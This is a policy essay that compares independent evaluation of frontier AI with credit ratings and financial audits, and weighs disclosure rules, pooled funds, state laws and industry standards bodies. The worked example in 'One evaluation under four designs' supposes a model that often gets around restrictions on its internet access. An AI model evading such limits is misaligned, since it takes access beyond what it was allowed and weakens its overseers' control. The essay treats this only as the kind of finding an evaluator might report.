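Credit ratings had legal force for decades before the mortgage crisis, whereas most AI evaluation has been voluntary. White and Partnoy argue that this legal force created a demand for lenient ratings, because it made a high rating worth money even to a buyer who didn't believe it.

Suppose a bank must hold $8 million of its own capital against $100 million of BBB bonds, but only $1.6 million if the bonds are rated AAA. If each dollar of capital costs the bank ten cents a year more than borrowed money, the higher rating saves it $640,000 a year. The issuer wants a high rating so that it can sell the bonds, and this saving gives the buyer a reason to want one too. An agency that becomes known for leniency may therefore keep their business even if they no longer respect it.

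This argument explains why customers didn't always punish inflated ratings, but it can't fully explain the mortgage crisis, because the law also relied on ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, which were sounder. The legal force of ratings probably did the most harm where issuers could redesign a complicated product to get the grade they wanted.

This lesson is largely irrelevant while AI evaluation is voluntary, but it will matter more as laws change. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. A pilot scheme in Connecticut may be closer to the rating rules. Kalkar and colleagues report that a company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit, so a favourable finding could be worth buying even if nobody found it convincing.

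Voluntary evaluation arguably has a worse defect, since a developer can decline it. Lawmakers can also require an evaluation without giving any legal advantage to companies that do well in it. That would avoid much of the problem with ratings, but it wouldn't guarantee a useful evaluation. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

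### Harm to people who never relied on the evaluation

An investor who distrusts a rating can demand a higher yield or buy something else. Investors can also sue, although American courts long treated ratings as protected opinions. But someone who falls ill because a criminal used AI to develop a disease may never have used the model or heard of its evaluator. Stein and colleagues describe developers as imposing such harms on third parties without their consent.

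If an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, the law is unsettled on whether the evaluator, the developer or the business using the system would be liable. Fathom warns that this uncertainty discourages people from becoming evaluators. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might attract more of them, but it would remove one of the penalties for careless work.

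The public's weak position makes the finance lesson stronger, because an evaluator has less to fear from the people it lets down. One could reply that the contrast with finance is less clear than this suggests. Many people who lost their jobs after 2008 had never bought a mortgage security, and most investors did not demand higher yields to protect themselves during the boom.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could act for the public, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. This incentive works best for moderate harms. An insurer that sold a $1 billion policy pays the same $1 billion whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to pay for a careful estimate of the most extreme risks.

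### Evaluators who believe in a cause

Some critics expect mission-driven evaluators to exaggerate the dangers of AI, a bias that finance has rarely had to address. Rating agencies seem to have become too harsh after the Dodd-Frank Act because they feared lawsuits, but lawmakers can change that kind of incentive more easily than they can change an evaluator's convictions.

Finance offers little help with political and ideological bias, and one of its remedies could make that bias worse. If evaluators stop taking developers' money, more of the work may go to people whom donors support because they share the donors' concerns. Kalkar and colleagues note that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify.

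A false alarm can also be hard to expose. If an evaluator warns that a model is dangerous, the developer adds safeguards, and no disaster follows, that outcome doesn't show whether the warning was wrong. An evaluator that is too alarmed may therefore go uncorrected for as long as one that is too lenient.

Conviction doesn't always lead to error, however. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster has good reason to find out which models are actually dangerous, and repeated exaggeration would make later warnings easier to ignore. Commitment to a cause may also help an evaluator resist pressure from a developer, whereas Andersen's fees did not help its partners resist pressure from clients.

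Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record their questions and methods before testing, explain any later changes, and report exploratory findings separately. This would make it harder for evaluators to keep searching for an alarming result and then present it as the purpose of the test. Evaluators could still choose alarming questions, so Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks call for an evaluation.

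## Proposals and laws for independent AI evaluation

Plans for independent AI evaluation borrow heavily from finance. Some set rules on which ties evaluators may have and which they must disclose. Others license evaluators, require developers to use them, or have someone other than the developer choose and pay them. Several developers also want to run their own standards body. Finance offers good evidence for a few of these ideas and very little for the rest.

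### Conduct rules for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, the group of evaluation organisations that published the open letter on independence, has a standard called AEF-1, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The standard's nearest precedent is the set of rules on auditors' ties to their clients.

The question about money in section 2.2 is whether the developer exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", which is different from whether the developer paid it. A developer that provided 60 per cent of an evaluator's income could put it out of business by leaving, but would have no formal control if it owned no shares in the evaluator and appointed none of its directors.

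*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the clause covers only the developer under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. OpenAI's embedded evaluators include Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The usual worry is that an evaluator will be too lenient, but here Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Under a stricter rule for American heart-disease guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

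AEF-1 addresses shares that an evaluator's spouse or equivalent partner holds directly. Bak-Coleman argues that it is too lenient about other family ties and friendships, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The AEF-1 checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. This leaves out people who left one of these companies last month, recently finished a consulting job for one or are considering an offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI to METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job.

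Evidence from finance suggests that the checklist's most serious gap is its omission of job offers, because rating analysts favoured the companies they were about to join. One evaluator on METR's November study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't ask about them, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them, but anyone who read only the checklist would have missed the conflict.

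Bak-Coleman's post appeared on 3 December 2026. People involved in the forum had recommended AEF-1 to Bak-Coleman after an earlier post criticised the members' funding and staff, which was a partial reply. They could also argue that the field is too small to exclude everyone who recently worked at a developer. That is a reasonable argument against a ban, but not against disclosure, because disclosure would exclude nobody.

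Even a complete checklist would have limited effect. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from denying future access to an evaluator it dislikes.

### Pooled funds and neutral assignment

Donations and developers' fees currently fund evaluators of advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both want an accurate estimate of the risk. But they don't recommend a payment model, because evidence on how the alternatives perform is so scarce. Charging the businesses that use AI would be closest to investor-pays and would have the same weakness. If one hospital paid for an evaluation, every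 other hospital using the same AI would benefit without paying.

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed that leading developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund with contributions from its founding members. Pooling would make an evaluator less dependent on any one developer, but the industry as a whole could still stop contributing.

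Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh would give the government a larger role. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), they propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. The plan resembles the Franken-Wicker plan for credit ratings, which never took effect. But the fees would be opt-in, so developers with the most to hide could stay out unless customers or government buyers insisted on an audit from the clearinghouse.

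Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan, in which the law would require developers to pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a role in governing the fund's administrator. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject bidders who lacked the necessary skill or security, then compare the remaining bids on price. The developer could object to the winner because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but couldn't choose the replacement.

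The fund would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. A separate oversight body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator and review a selection of finished evaluations, some chosen at random, much as the PCAOB inspects audits. Good reviews would help an evaluator win later assignments, which answers the objection to the ratings plan that an agency with guaranteed work has little reason to do it well.

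Part of the fund would pay for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The repeats matter because the Gujarat experiment tested random assignment only in combination with rechecks.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing arrangements, but none combines compulsory fees, a neutral payer and assigned private evaluators. American drug companies pay compulsory fees, but these support government reviewers. Listed companies also pay fees, which support the PCAOB rather than their audits. Meta paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support its Oversight Board for six years. The board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

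The plan therefore has support from a promising experiment but no full-scale precedent. Its designers also have an interest in it, because Kalkar and Chowdhury work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could receive money from such a fund.

### Licences and mandates

Several states have passed laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the state and federal measures in October 2026 and mention no pooled fund or assigning body in any of them. The entries below on who chooses and pays the IVOs are therefore partly inferred.

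| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use one? | Who chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | No named authority | Large developers, every year | Apparently the developer |
| California SB 813 | Law; IVOs need designation by 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No | Whoever wants an evaluation |
| California AB 1405 | Law; auditors must register by 2029 | Same agency keeps the register | No | Unchanged |
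| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot scheme | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five | No | State picks the five; participating companies apparently choose among them and pay |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July, since revised; not law | Commerce Department (July version) | Very large developers, twice a year (July version) | Apparently the developer, from licensed evaluators |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government supplies its own evaluators | Yes | Government chooses and presumably pays |

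Illinois's law, the strictest of the state laws, requires auditors to be "financially independent" of the companies they audit. The effect depends on what that phrase means. If it bars auditors from taking any fee from the developer, someone else must pay for the audits, and the survey doesn't identify who that would be. If it bars them only from owning shares in the developer or relying heavily on one client, developers can hire their own auditors, much as listed companies do.

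California will approve evaluators without requiring anyone to use them. The SEC similarly approved rating agencies, and its approval became valuable mainly because other rules relied on it. California's designation could become valuable in the same way if courts, insurers or government buyers start to treat it as proof of safety. Connecticut's limit of five evaluators may keep a pilot manageable, but a permanent limit could protect incumbents, as the SEC's slow approval of new agencies did.

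Virginia has commissioned a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. This power to revoke is a sensible addition, because the evidence from finance supports inspecting assessors much more strongly than it supports licensing them.

In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license evaluators to audit advanced models twice a year, and would override some state AI laws. The FRONTIER AI Act followed in July. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described later versions in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. Trahan's revised FRONTIER bill would let the government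 block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Neither bill would override stronger state laws.

Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft. Under this draft, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that thresholds like these ignore more common harms. Acting only on imminent catastrophes would also let developers safely ignore most other findings. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants most likely to face penalties.

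The European Union relies on a voluntary code. Brundage and colleagues explain that developers who sign it must have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. In return, regulators presume they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed as of January 2026.

### Industry standards and the White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not said what enforcement powers it would have.

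The companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA works under the SEC's supervision, whereas the AI body would have no government oversight, though the companies had originally wanted some. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against the companies' plan (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

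Without a supervisor, the body would resemble the accountants' own oversight board before 2002 more than FINRA. Peer review had some value in that period, so an industry body might still do useful work on test methods and incident reports. Letting it certify auditors is harder to defend, because the companies would help decide who was fit to judge them. Graham Steele similarly draws on financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

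President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A developer should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of directors that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

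This arrangement resembles the one used in company audits. Enron also had an audit committee of directors, and it never learned that Andersen had taken Carl Bass off the account. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord also doesn't say who is qualified to be an independent evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them, which is close to what Andersen did with Enron's Raptors.

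Schellman would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, which would favour established firms over newer ones. The criticism is still right, because the accord would not prevent the arrangement Desai describes.

### One evaluation under four designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 15 March, and an outside evaluation is due on 1 February. The evaluator finds that the model often gets around restrictions on its internet access, and recommends two more months of work. Each day of delay would cost the developer $5 million, so taking the advice would cost about $300 million, compared with $2 million for the evaluation.

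A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can retaliate against unfavorable findings by giving future contracts to somebody else or cutting off access. It may not need to do either, because it could dispute the method, ask for further tests and delay publication. If the contract is confidential, outsiders may never learn that there was a disagreement.

If a board chooses the evaluator and the developer still pays, the developer no longer controls the $12 million of future work. But it can still answer requests for data slowly, dispute the bill or tell the board that the evaluator was incompetent. The board could also retaliate by quietly dropping an evaluator who causes trouble. Britain already has a similar arrangement in finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint a "skilled person" to review a firm and make the firm pay.

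Under a pooled fund with assignment, the developer has already paid, so it cannot withhold the evaluator's fee. It could still refuse to hand over some records. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an arbitrator would settle that dispute, but if the ruling delayed the evaluation by four weeks, the report would arrive on 1 March, only two weeks before release. Later, the developer could join others in lobbying for a smaller levy, but the loss would be spread across all evaluators, making this a weaker way to punish one of them for a particular finding. The fund's administrator could do more damage by assigning the evaluator no more work, so its decisions need published reasons and a right of appeal.

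A government tester doesn't depend on the developer for a contract, but if testing is voluntary, the developer can decline to take part next time. If testing is compulsory, the developer can complain to the White House or Congress, and officials could then cut the testers' budget, replace their director or hold back the report. Officials might also take these steps unprompted if they wanted the model for the government's own use.

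Two pressures remain in all four cases. An evaluator may want to work for the developer later, so a cooling-off period is needed whoever pays for the evaluation. The developer also still has $300 million at stake, so it will resist a bad finding however the evaluator is paid. Unless someone has the power to stop the release, the developer can accept the report and still release the model on 15 March.

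### Objections to the plans

Cost is the weakest objection for large developers. If five of them had combined annual revenue of $200 billion, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise $100 million a year, enough for 200 evaluators at $500,000 each. Smaller companies could suffer more. Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might give up on a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit. Illinois avoids this by covering only large developers, but that leaves out any dangerous model from a small one.

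Delay is a more serious problem. If a developer releases a model every two months, an annual audit coincides with about one release in six, and a twice-yearly audit with about one in three. Every model could be evaluated before release, but if each evaluation took eight weeks and began only when the model was finished, every release would be about two months late. Evaluators could start during training instead, but they would need access that developers have only begun to grant.

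The shortage of experts is real but easy to exaggerate. METR's study of Anthropic took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, to examine one question. Examining six questions of that size at five developers twice a year would take about 1,650 person-weeks, or around 36 people working full-time. A few hundred people already do this kind of work. Brundage and colleagues likewise think evaluators could probably cover the field at a basic level, but not yet at the most demanding levels they propose.

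Experts without ties to developers are harder to find. A rule that excluded anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would shrink a pool that already overlaps heavily with developers' staff. This is a good reason to spend part of any levy on training, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. Accountants could fill some of the gap, since they know how to test a company's controls. Their professional institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, now offer a joint assessment with quarterly technical retesting.

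Political capture threatens every design that relies on government. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason to leave the audits to private firms. But its proposed clearinghouse would also be federal, so it would face some of the same pressure. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body outside government might be better insulated, but they also want a public authority to approve the fund's budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. The SEC used that power to cut the PCAOB's budget for 2026.

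Trump has said he may set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, but has not said who would sit on it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. There is no evidence that the gift affected policy on evaluation. Still, a board whose members the president could appoint and dismiss would lack independence in appearance.

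False assurance may be the hardest problem to solve, because people would be more willing to trust a weak test if it came from a good institution. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to one version of a system and one set of uses, and would require evaluators to state publicly what they left out. These requirements would help careful readers, but many people will see only that a model passed.

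Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is the best auditors currently achieve, they still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. Illinois will require its first audits in 2028, and unless methods improve quickly, a developer could pass one while hiding a serious problem.
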